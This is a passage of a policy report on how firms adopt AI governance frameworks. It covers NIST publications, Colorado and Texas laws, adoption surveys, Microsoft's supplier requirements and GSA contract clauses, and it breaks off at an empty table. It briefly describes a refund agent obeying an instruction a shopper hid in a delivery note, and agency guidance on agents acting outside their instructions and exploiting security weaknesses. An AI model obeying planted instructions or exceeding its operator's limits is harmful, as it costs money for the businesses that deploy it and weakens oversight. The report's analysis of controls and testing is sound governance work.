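NIST's renamed topic page still lists the AI RMF under its old name, the AI Risk Management Framework, so a contract that cites it by name still works. But NIST has also changed its numbering. The AI RMF is NIST AI 100-1, and NIST's earlier report on attacks against machine learning was in the same AI series. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of that report as SP 2400-102. If the revised AI RMF also gets a new name and number, purchasing departments will have to work out whether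 their old clauses refer to it.

NIST published steadily under both vocabularies. It took comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. On 2 November it released a report on a May workshop about incidents that drew more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the report, cites the Action Plan as the reason for the work. The November draft on attacks focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

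On 24 November, CAISSI then requested comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. A buyer could one day cite a finished document of this kind in a contract, though it would suit a frontier developer better than the example vendor, whose main worry is incorrect refunds.

The most detailed of these publications came in October 2026, when NIST's CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It contains ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and the last three practices concern informing affected parties,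 the government and the public.

The agencies advise developers to give an agent only the access its task needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and build a way to stop it quickly. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses often. They should also red-team their controls before relying on them, run drills, and work with independent outside auditors and evaluators. The agencies do not say how many attacks a control must withstand, and they leave further work on scoring incident severity for later.

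The agencies define a "control incident" more narrowly than a customer might assume. The agent must take significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks limits set by its operator. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example, so the vendor might have a control incident if its agent started paying large refunds on its own initiative. If the agent instead obeyed an instruction that a shopper had hidden in a delivery note, the vendor would still lose the money, but this would not be a control incident because the agencies count a malicious instruction as an instruction. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and the agencies say only that they "may also apply" to deployers.

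The three agencies used NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for cross-references. It is an older voluntary framework that many security departments already know, and NIST is also basing the Cyber AI Profile on it. The volume of publications has held up well, but much of the new work treats AI as a security problem. That work does little to address fairness, one of the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

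### Colorado's defence and its repeal

Neither Biden's order nor the Action Plan gave companies legal protection for following the AI RMF. Colorado tried to do so with Senate Bill 24-205, which its legislature passed in May 2024. The bill aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or heavily influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care.

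The act required firms that deployed high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, and it made the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 benchmarks for judging whether the programme was reasonable. It also gave firms an affirmative defence, which is a defence that the firm itself must prove. The firm had to show that it had found its violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, had cured the violation, and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The act named the same two frameworks for this purpose.

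The act would probably have covered the tool the example vendor uses to sort job applications, but not the refund agent. The vendor would then have had a reason to adopt a framework even if no customer asked for one. It would also have had a reason to test for discrimination, because a firm that never looked for it could hardly show that it had found and cured any, even if its policies were perfect. This was a better incentive than most in this field because it rewarded firms for discovering bad results.

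Colorado's AI act never took effect. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which dropped both the defence and the duty to run a risk programme. Any vendor that had begun work on ISO/IEC 42001 because of Colorado's law lost that reason less than seven weeks before the act was due to start.

### What Texas gives firms that follow the NIST profile

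Texas took a narrower approach in House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The act mainly forbids developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. It does not require private firms to run a risk programme. Only the state attorney general can enforce the bans, and a firm first gets 60 days to fix a violation.

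A firm has a defence under the act if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. An internal review counts only if the firm substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably count as another recognised framework, though the act does not name it. Testing, including red-teaming, has no framework condition, so a firm that finds a violation this way can have the defence without adopting the profile.

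The benefit is probably small for a firm like the example vendor. The Texas bans depend on intent, so an agent that treats some shoppers worse by accident does not break them, and the vendor has little need for a defence. The defence would matter more to a company whose staff had built something forbidden without its managers' knowledge. Colorado's act would have penalised ordinary carelessness and rewarded firms for reducing it, so its defence would have been much more useful.

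The Texas provision appears to remain in force. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so it had no regular session in 2026 to repeal the act. Federal action is the larger threat. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process to identify state AI laws to challenge, and in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to bring the challenges. In March the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws. The Wilson Center's review, which runs to late August, mentions no case against Texas, and Congress had not enacted the standard by then. The administration also proposed letting states keep their procurement powers, so a state could still put AI requirements in its own contracts even if it could no longer regulate private firms.

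The defence in the Texas act also refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, so any federal revision of the profile would change what firms must follow in Texas without a vote by the state legislature. Even under the current text, a court would have to decide what counts as substantial compliance with a document that lets each firm choose among its suggested actions. A vendor that wanted to rely on the defence would need records of which actions it chose, why it left out the others, and what its reviews found.

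## How many firms use the frameworks

Nobody has an exact count of the firms that use the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. A firm can follow the AI RMF without telling NIST, and no official body adds up the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The evidence is a handful of surveys, mostly from companies that sell governance software, audits or advice, and one rough estimate of the number of certificates. In the surveys that give a figure, between a third and a half of organisations say they use the AI RMF or take account of it. But respondents mostly work in governance, risk or privacy, so the share among all firms is probably lower.

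### Surveys that name the frameworks

The most useful survey is one that the consulting firm McKinsey ran with Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI. About 500 organisations took part in December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The respondents were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. When asked which rules and standards influenced their decisions about responsible AI, 36% of organisations named ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% named the AI RMF, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). More named the EU's AI Act (43%) and its data protection law, the GDPR (60%), while 12% chose none of the options.

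A firm can truthfully name a framework as an influence after changing very little. The example vendor's chief executive could do so after reading a summary of the AI RMF and dropping one feature from the refund agent. The survey also had no respondents from China. Even a random sample of 500 would have a margin of error of about four points, so the three-point gap between the two frameworks is too small to show which one matters more.

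*From blueprint to reality*, a report by the audit and compliance software company AuditBoard, gives a higher figure. In June 2025 the research firm Panterra Group polled 412 information security, compliance and risk professionals for the report, and 49% of their organisations were "aligning with" the AI RMF. Only 25% had a fully implemented AI governance programme, so at least about half of the aligned organisations had not finished theirs. Only 25% documented their models, although much of the AI RMF's Measure function is documentation.

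In the same poll, 40% of the organisations reported evaluating third-party models, and 67% reported formal AI risk assessments of third-party models or vendors. Firms that gave either answer may not have run any tests, because they might have counted a questionnaire sent to a supplier.

The earliest figure comes from a 2023 survey of members of IAPP, the privacy association, which drew more than 500 responses from over 50 countries between May and July (LaLonde and Kanthasamy, *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*). IAPP (2024) reported that 42% used the AI RMF to manage AI risk and 25% used no framework. NIST had published the AI RMF only about five months before the survey. Few firms could have worked through its 72 subcategories in that time, so many of the 42% were probably still reading it or had just started using it.

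A fourth survey, by the compliance software company Hyperproof, asked about both frameworks but is harder to use. *Top 5 Takeaways from the 2026 IT Risk and Compliance Benchmark Report* (2026) is based on 1,002 responses from November and December 2025, nearly half of them from technology companies. In *GRC Teams Scale AI Governance* (2026), Hyperproof says that AI governance has entered "mainstream planning" and that larger organisations adopt AI standards more often, but the text gives no percentage for either framework.

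### Policies and working programmes

Other surveys ask about AI governance in general, without naming a framework in their published results. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related jobs. Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), produced with the software company konaAI, covers 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders. Schellman's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026) is based on a Researchscape poll, conducted in April and May 2026, of 525 US professionals at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue. Schellman certifies firms to ISO/IEC 42001, so it benefits if firms feel unprepared.

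| Survey | Respondents | Have an AI policy | Have a full programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | Over 3,400 | 38% (formal and comprehensive) | – |
| Schellman | 525 | 57% (formal) | 27% ("fully mature") |
| Compliance Week | 193 | – | About 25% ("strong") |
| AuditBoard | 412 | – | 25% ("fully implemented") |
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | About 500 | 89% (any responsible AI policy) | About 30% (level 3 or higher out of 4 on governance) |

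The policy figures vary widely because the surveys asked different people about different things. The programme figures are surprisingly close, at between 25% and 30%. All of them are self-assessments that no outsider checked. Still, it seems that about a quarter of the organisations in these samples believe their AI governance is fully working, and that many more have written a policy.

In Schellman's survey of 525 firms, 74% thought they could pass an AI compliance audit. Schellman claims in its headline that only 27% "actually are" ready, but 27% is the share that call their own programmes fully mature, and a firm can pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit without a fully mature programme. Schellman did not audit the firms, so it doesn't know how many would pass.

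Some of ISACA's other findings are more worrying than the policy figures. Of its respondents, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting one down. Some of them may not know because they work in other departments, but that would also be a problem in an emergency.

Firms as small as the example vendor barely appear in these surveys. Schellman's survey excluded them. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) describes an IAPP survey from spring 2024 in which only 8% of more than 670 respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 100 employees. Money probably matters too. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, while most of those with under $1 billion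 expected to spend less than $5 million. The surveys are therefore better evidence about the vendor's large customers than about the vendor.

### Counting certificates

Certificates should be easier to count than use of the frameworks, because each one is an issued document. Older standards have an annual total. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, covering 179,877 sites. The summary includes 16 standards, one of them with only 26 certificates worldwide, but omits ISO/IEC 42001.

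The only total for 2026 comes from NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), which gives roughly 350 certified organisations by mid-2026. NovelVista sells courses for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors and credits the figure to unnamed "industry compilations", but warns that there is no official register. Such a compilation would probably miss small firms that never announced their certificates, so 350 may well be too low. If it is roughly right, there are about 276 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for each organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

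Even a rough total of certified organisations helps to interpret the surveys. In the McKinsey and Stanford survey, 36% of about 500 organisations, or about 180, named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence. Most of them do not hold a certificate, unless the survey happened to reach half of all the certified organisations in the world. The older standard, ISO/IEC 27001, shows a similar gap between use and certification. In Hyperproof's *Scaling Smart* (2026), 53% of respondents use it, yet the United States had only 4,260 certificates for it in 2024.

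An accurate count is hard to get because private certification bodies, rather than ISO, inspect firms and award certificates, according to CEPA, a policy institute. Each body keeps its own records. The accreditation authorities could combine these records, but ISO's rules for certifying firms against the AI standard are still recent, and the international forum that linked the authorities became part of a new organisation, Global ACI, in January 2026, according to TRECCERT. A list of accredited certificates would also miss firms certified by bodies that work without accreditation.

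A total for "ISO/IEC 42001 certifications" could mix people with firms, because TRECCERT issues ISO/IEC 42001 credentials to individuals who pass an exam. CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified, and notes that the large technology companies obtained certificates for parts of their AI operations. A count of certified firms would treat Microsoft the same as a firm with one certified chatbot.

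Official totals can mislead too. The number of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in the ISO Survey rose from 47,291 in 2023 to 96,709 in 2024, and certificates for workplace safety nearly tripled. A change in who reported their data is a likelier explanation than so many firms getting certified in a single year. China had 355,480 of the workplace safety certificates in 2024, almost as many as the worldwide increase of 357,361. After a first official total for ISO/IEC 42001 is published, the next year's total could jump in the same way without many new firms getting certified.

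### The Fortune 500 claim

There is no known source for the common claim that 40 to 60% of Fortune 500 companies, the 500 US companies with the highest revenue, use the AI RMF. None of the surveys above sampled the Fortune 500, and no other known poll or company count could have produced the figure. A 20-point range would also be odd for a survey, which normally reports one number for each question.

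The range may come from IAPP's 42% and AuditBoard's 49%, though this is a guess. If so, the figures were misused, because IAPP's respondents came from more than 50 countries and many worked for organisations well outside the Fortune 500.

The claim could still be roughly true if "use" is defined loosely. Large companies have the staff and budgets for this work, and half of them may well mention the AI RMF in a policy. If "use" meant organising work by the framework, the share would probably be much smaller. Until someone defines the term and asks the companies, the claim is not evidence that the market has adopted the AI RMF.

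### Before and after January 2025

If federal support had been the main reason firms used the AI RMF, use should have fallen or at least grown more slowly after President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025.

The three figures for the AI RMF are 42% in mid-2023, 49% in June 2025, and 33% around the end of 2025. They don't show a trend, because the surveys asked different people whether they used the framework, were aligning with it, or were influenced by it. The 42% figure predates Biden's order by at least three months, so many privacy professionals had taken up the AI RMF before the White House began promoting it. This is some evidence that they didn't need the promotion.

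The McKinsey and Stanford survey is better for this purpose because it included similar questions in 2024. Organisations' average score for responsible AI maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 out of 4, and the share without any responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. But the 2024 survey did not offer ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF as answers, so there is no earlier figure for either. ISACA found that the share with formal AI policies rose from 28% to 38%, but this was from 2025 to 2026, both after the change.

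The best hint of a federal effect is that scores rose least in North America, from 2.1 to 2.2, compared with 2.0 to 2.3 in Europe, 2.2 to 2.5 in Asia-Pacific and 1.8 to 2.2 in Latin America. Washington's retreat may have discouraged North American firms, but a difference this small could also be chance, especially with 500 organisations spread over four regions.

McKinsey interprets its survey differently. It notes that the influence of some regulatory frameworks declined and suggests that firms' motive is shifting from compliance to business value. The GDPR did fall from 65% to 60% and the OECD's AI principles from 21% to 16%. But the EU AI Act and the "US Presidential Executive Order on AI" each gained two points, and the share of organisations saying that nothing on the list influenced them fell from 17% to 12%. That drop may come from the two options added in the second survey, since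 a firm that followed only ISO/IEC 42001 had nowhere to record it in 2024. The executive order that most people would have had in mind in 2024 had been revoked by the second survey, and Trump had signed others, so the 21% who chose that option may have been thinking of different documents.

Firms could have had other reasons for adopting a framework. One is European law, which applies to many American companies that sell in Europe. In Schellman's survey, 29% of the US respondents said their companies had taken action on the EU AI Act. Another is that firms expected American rules even while the federal government was stepping back. Schellman found that 89% had prepared for US regulations, but its polling ended on 11 May 2026, three days before Colorado replaced its AI act. Some of those companies were presumably preparing for the old Colorado act, so the share might have been lower in June.

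Growth in the frameworks' use after January 2025 does not show that federal support was unimportant, because use might have grown faster if the support had continued. A firm that hired a governance team in 2024 would still have been building its programme in 2026, regardless of federal policy. More firms were also using AI, so more had AI systems to govern.

A better study would ask the same firms the same question every year, separate those that sell in Europe from those that don't, and ask who wanted them to adopt the framework. AuditBoard writes that firms align with the AI RMF because they "see strategic upside", including a good impression on customers and investors, but it gives no percentage for that motive. The options in the McKinsey and Stanford survey were laws, government principles and standards, and did not include customers or insurers. If the example vendor had adopted the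 AI RMF because its biggest customer insisted, it would have ticked the same box as a firm that adopted it for fear of regulators.

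## Corporate customers and supplier requirements

A large company can make a framework a condition of sale by refusing to order from suppliers that can't show they follow it. Microsoft does this through its Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance (SSPA) programme, whose rules it publishes. According to the programme's web page, SSPA covers suppliers worldwide that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential data, or use AI systems, in their work for the company. A new supplier cannot start work until it has finished its compliance tasks.

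### One supplier's path through the programme

Suppose a Microsoft manager wants the example vendor's refund agent for an online shop. The manager sponsors the vendor's enrolment, and the vendor fills in a profile of the work it wants to be eligible for. In version 12 of the rules, Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) divides AI suppliers into publishers and deployers. Publishers develop, own, manage or control an AI system that they provide to Microsoft. Deployers run or integrate a system, including one that another company built. The vendor didn't train the model, but it controls the agent, so it would declare itself a publisher. Both groups need independent assurance, so the choice makes little difference.

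The vendor then has 90 days to attest to Microsoft's 63 Supplier Data Protection Requirements, the last 13 of which, known as Section K, concern AI. Someone authorized to sign for the company answers each one every year. Microsoft reviews every answer of "does not apply" and every claim that a law or contract conflicts with a requirement. It can also choose to ask for evidence behind a "compliant" answer. A supplier that gives one of the first two answers is therefore more certain to be reviewed than one that answers "compliant" to everything.

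For AI systems, Microsoft requires the vendor to back its signature by either hiring an independent assessor to check it against Section K or submitting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The vendor also handles shoppers' personal data and sells its software as an online service, so it needs separate independent assurance for the programme's other sections, and possibly an ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate. A company of 60 people could therefore have to pay for two certificates to win one customer.

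The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, whose work is narrower than the term "independent assessment" suggests. Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) defines the assessor's role as validating the supplier's own attestation by gathering the evidence listed beside each requirement. The form accepts only four entries: compliant, local legal conflict, contractual conflict, and does not apply. It has no entry for failure because the supplier must correct every problem before submitting the letter. Assessors note the problems they found in a remarks column, and Microsoft can ask for their working papers.

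Once Microsoft accepts the documents, the supplier's status turns green. Microsoft's purchasing tools check for this status before allowing an order. If a supplier misses the 90-day deadline, its status turns red, it gets no new orders for the work the programme covers, and it risks removal from the accounts payable system. Programme staff cannot grant extensions. Since version 12, a supplier's status can also turn red if it fails to provide evidence or to respond to requests about an incident. Sefchick (2026), in *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates*, a consultant's guide for suppliers, writes that Microsoft already did this in practice.

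These consequences are stronger than anything in the AI RMF, but they follow from missing documents and unanswered requests. Microsoft does not list a bad test result among the causes.

### What Section K requires

Most of Section K, which Microsoft (2026) revised in March, concerns contracts, records and communication. The vendor must have AI terms in its contract with Microsoft, make someone responsible for the agent, carry out a risk assessment, and log failures, hallucinations and reported misuse, along with how it responded.

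Some items would improve a careless supplier's practices. Item 53 requires the vendor to have an incident plan that states how long it takes to roll back the whole system and how long to switch off a feature. Many of the professionals in ISACA's poll could not say how long a shutdown would take. Under item 63, if an agent turns out to be unfit for an intended use, the vendor must stop advertising that use, tell its customers, and either fix the problem or withdraw the system.

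Item 60 comes closest to model evaluation. For each intended use, the supplier provides performance metrics, evidence of accuracy, and an account of how far the results carry over to other situations. It also defines acceptable error ranges, including false positive and false negative rates. For the refund agent, a false positive might be refunding a shopper who was owed nothing, and a false negative might be refusing one who was owed money. The supplier also documents its defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), poisoned training data, and attempts to extract the system's instructions.

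In item 60, Microsoft does not specify a test or a minimum number of trials, and it lets the supplier decide what error rate is acceptable. The vendor that reads 50 conversations and the vendor that runs 6,000 attacks could therefore both comply. The disclosure still improves on the frameworks, because a Microsoft manager who read both files would see how differently the two vendors had tested, which neither the AI RMF nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show. The vendor must also notify Microsoft when the agent's functions change or new information about its accuracy appears, but it need not rerun any tests.

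### What changed in version 12

Section K of Microsoft's supplier requirements first appeared in version 10, in autumn 2024, with 18 items. One item read "Supplier must have Red Teaming of AI Systems" (Microsoft, 2024). Suppliers had to fix the vulnerabilities they found before deployment and keep records of the testing and the fixes. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025), for version 11, made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory for sensitive uses of AI, such as credit scoring, medical diagnosis, and systems that could generate disinformation to influence elections.

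Version 12 replaced these rules on 30 March 2026. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) lists the changes to individual requirements, and the two guides show the changes to the programme.

| | Version 11 (April 2025) | Version 12 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements in total | 67 | 63 |
| AI items in Section K | 18 | 13 |
| Red-teaming before deployment | Required | No such item |
| Groups at risk of worse service | Supplier must identify and disclose them | No such item |
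| Sensitive uses | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate required | No separate rule |
| Suppliers that need AI assurance | Publishers | Publishers and deployers |
| Who may assess Section K | An assessor on Microsoft's preferred list | Any qualified assessor |

Microsoft deleted three AI items, merged three into other requirements, and added a ban on "prohibited practices". It also added one requirement on network security, so the total fell from 67 to 63. Schellman describes the revision mainly as consolidation, which is fair for most of the list. One deleted item required suppliers to have a responsible AI programme, but they must still provide evidence of one for other items.

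Version 12 of Microsoft's supplier requirements dropped the items on red-teaming and groups at risk. Under version 11, a vendor whose agent refused refunds more often to shoppers who write imperfect English had to disclose that risk to Microsoft. Under version 12, the vendor might still mention the problem in its risk assessment or its list of system limitations, but no item covers groups of users.

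The change on sensitive uses has made some advice outdated. Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements*, written for version 10, says suppliers need the certificate for sensitive uses and cannot choose an assessment instead. A supplier following it today might buy a certificate it doesn't need, although a Microsoft department can still set extra requirements.

Microsoft's new guide gives no reason for dropping red-teaming. Sefchick sees the change as a move from a single testing expectation to wider accountability over the life of an AI system. Another possible reason is that version 12 added deployers, many of which run a product that another company built and may lack the skill or permission to attack it. Microsoft still supports red-teaming, since its security guidance for cloud customers, *Artificial Intelligence Security*, lists continuous AI red-teaming among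 its controls.

Microsoft's old red-teaming requirement was weak. Like NIST's advice on the subject, it set no numbers. Under Microsoft's definition, red-teaming requires only a group of testers who probe the system, which two employees could probably have done in an afternoon. But the requirement would at least have made suppliers try to break their own agents if they had never done so. The definition is still in version 12, although no requirement now uses it.

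### Certificate or assessment

Until March 2026, a supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could avoid an outside check of its red-teaming. Schellman, which sells both the assessment and the certification, compared all 18 items of the original Section K with the ISO/IEC standard and found a match for every item except red-teaming. Red-teaming results would benefit a firm's risk assessment and deployment plan, as Schellman noted, but a certified firm can do both without them. A certified supplier still attested that it did red-teaming, but unlike a supplier that chose the assessment, it didn't have to show an assessor its records.

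Version 12 removed this difference by removing the test from both routes. A smaller difference remains in item 60. Schellman matched the earlier version of that item to the ISO/IEC controls on technical documentation and information for users and other interested parties. A certification auditor would check whether the firm had decided what each audience needs to know and provided it. An assessor working from Microsoft's list would look for the error ranges, evidence of accuracy and defences against jailbreaks. A certified vendor could therefore have error ranges that no outsider had examined.

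The scope of the certificate is another weak point. For ISO/IEC 27001, Microsoft asks for a certificate that covers the service it is buying, and tells suppliers not to send one for a data centre. It sets no such condition for ISO/IEC 42001. A careful reviewer would presumably reject an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covered only the vendor's tool for sorting job applications, but the guide has no instruction to check the scope.

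The certificate has advantages too. Its audit covers the vendor's internal audits and management reviews, which Section K barely touches, and the vendor can show it to every customer, while a Section K letter is useful only to Microsoft. A vendor with several large customers therefore has good reason to choose the certificate, so Microsoft's programme probably spreads ISO/IEC 42001 well beyond its own purchases. The programme does little to spread the AI RMF, which appears in neither the guide nor the requirements.

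### Questionnaires and contract terms

The AI RMF spreads more easily through security questionnaires, which are the more common way for corporate buyers to check suppliers. Many buyers start from a standard list of questions about data protection, security and now AI. Glacis, a company that publishes a sample AI questionnaire, reports that in 2024 the widely used SIG questionnaire gained a section on AI risk based on the AI RMF.

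The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, published a questionnaire devoted to AI, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), on 23 June. It has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), and they follow a catalogue of 247 controls. Thirteen of those controls form a new section on model security, which includes protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The Alliance also provides tables that match the catalogue to the AI RMF, the Generative AI Profile and AIUC-1. A vendor that completes the questionnaire will have addressed much of what the AI RMF covers, perhaps without having read the framework.

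The questions tend to concern procedures, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's example "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" Suppliers can justify their answers and provide evidence. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* advises auditors to check whether developers' assessments address bias, robustness and adversarial threats, and whether technical audits such as red-teaming are formalised. These checks are sensible, but a developer could have a formal red-teaming procedure and still get terrible results.

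Buyers also ask open questions. Wolfia's *What AI risk assessments do you perform?* (2026) explains one of them to suppliers. The buyer's reviewer is checking whether AI risk management is "a process or an improvisation", and wants to know what triggers an assessment, such as a new model or provider. Wolfia's sample answer, which vendors can adapt, mentions assessments before launch and whenever models change materially. The example vendor could paste that in within a minute, so a reviewer would learn far more by asking for the most recent assessment and its date.

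A supplier can avoid answering the same questions for every customer by publishing its answers in the Cloud Security Alliance's public STAR registry. For level 1 of the AI scheme, the supplier submits the completed questionnaire. For level 2, according to the Alliance, it also needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its answers must pass Valid-AI-ted, an automated system that scores the questionnaire but does not test the supplier's AI. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk have submitted entries, and that Microsoft and Zendesk reached level 2 within weeks of the launch. Sierra and Zendesk both sell AI agents for customer service, so they would compete with the example vendor. If their customers come to expect a registry entry, the vendor will probably need one too.

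There is little public evidence of what buyers do with the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance writes in *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* that AI-specific risk "has become part of procurement", but it runs the registry and has an interest in suppliers believing this. AuditBoard's poll shows that many organisations assess outside models and vendors, but not how often a poor answer ended a sale. Reviewers may reject suppliers, negotiate fixes, or file the answers without acting on them. Microsoft's programme is unusual because the consequence is public and purchasing software enforces it.

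A contract can give a questionnaire similar force. If the chain of shoe shops attaches the vendor's answers to the contract as promises, a false answer becomes a breach. The chain could also copy Microsoft's rule that suppliers report changes to their functions and new information on accuracy. Without such a clause, the answers describe the agent only as it was when the vendor filled in the form, and the developer may replace the model a month later.

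### Who has the leverage

Microsoft can set 63 requirements and a deadline, and make the vendor pay the assessor, because the vendor would suffer far more than Microsoft if they stopped doing business. The shoe chain has less power over the vendor, but it can still buy a different agent. The vendor is in a much weaker position with its model developer.

Microsoft's rules lead the vendor into that negotiation because they contain a flow-down clause, a term that a supplier must pass on to its own suppliers. Under item 24, a subcontractor that processes Microsoft's data must accept written terms at least as protective as those between the supplier and Microsoft. The developer will probably count as a subcontractor if the agent sends it shoppers' messages. The vendor then needs those terms from a company that may serve thousands of firms under a standard contract. If the developer refuses, the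 vendor can look for another developer, give up the sale, or sign anyway and risk being asked for the subcontract.

The terms that vendors must pass on to their AI suppliers mostly leave out model evaluation. Under item 55, Microsoft requires the vendor to have a signed agreement with its AI suppliers that covers data handling, confidentiality, intellectual property, liability and incident response, but not testing. A developer that signs this agreement therefore doesn't have to give the vendor any test results under this item.

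Developers' registry entries show what customers can get without negotiating. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In August 2026, its *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) still contained a self-assessment on the Alliance's general cloud questionnaire, a set of yes, no or not-applicable questions with space for explanations. The vendor can attach either entry to its own paperwork, but it has to test its own agent to find out how often the model would invent a refund rule.

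A developer that sells directly to Microsoft enters the same programme, since Microsoft lists large language models among the systems that publishers provide, but it would have an easier time than the vendor. If it already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it can submit that instead of a Section K assessment. It may also be able to negotiate, because Microsoft lets contract terms override its data protection requirements if the supplier can identify those terms. Microsoft has little reason to grant such terms to a small vendor it could replace, but much more to grant them to a developer whose model its products depend on.

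A vendor has some leverage if its agent can run on either of two developers' models, because it can choose the one with better terms. Switching is harder because error rates measured on the old model are weak evidence about the new one. The vendor that ran 6,000 automated attacks could rerun them on both models before deciding and use the results in the negotiation.

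## Government purchasing and bank supervision

A government that does not regulate AI in general can still set terms for the AI it buys, though these bind only the firms that want its business. In 2026 the United States did this through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies order from. GSA wrote a standard AI clause for those contracts, GSAR 552.239-7001, and rewrote it twice in under seven months. Bank supervisors influence AI vendors less directly. They question a bank about the AI it uses, and the bank has to get many of the answers from its vendors.

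Suppose a federal agency rents out campsites and wants the example vendor's agent to answer campers' questions and refund cancelled bookings. The vendor would probably sell through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of approved commercial suppliers. GSA can change the terms for everyone in the catalogue at once. In April, the law firm Bradley (2026) expected suppliers to get 60 days to accept the AI clause or risk losing their contracts.

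### Three versions of one clause

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every contract for AI capabilities. It would have made the vendor responsible for its developer's compliance and banned any AI component that a foreign entity made or controlled. GSA also wanted a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and did not want the system to refuse tasks because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Developers often restrict what customers may do with their models, so these terms could have disabled a safeguard. GSA released the draft after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

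Companies objected to the breadth of the draft, the licence and the foreign ban, which covered even open-source data and research. GSA extended the comment period, postponed the clause and rewrote much of it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). GSA published the new draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on 17 June. It covered only large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to prompts, and only when they process government data.

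GSA's June draft also divided the AI supply chain into four roles, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes as aligned with the AI RMF. A developer trains the model or makes it available, an operator hosts and runs it, an integrator adapts it to a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished product. Each role had its own flow-down clause. The example vendor would have been both integrator and service provider, and its model developer would probably have been the operator too. The vendor would have had to identify the role or roles of every AI supplier before it knew which terms to pass on.

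In June, GSA added an exception that lets contractors withhold source code, model weights and other trade secrets. This seems reasonable for weights, but a vendor might also try to claim trade-secret protection for its test methods, which a buyer most needs to see.

Comments closed on 3 August, and GSA issued the clause in late September without formal rulemaking. It used a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026) lets contracting offices use immediately. The clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rule, for which there are no dates. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

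| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
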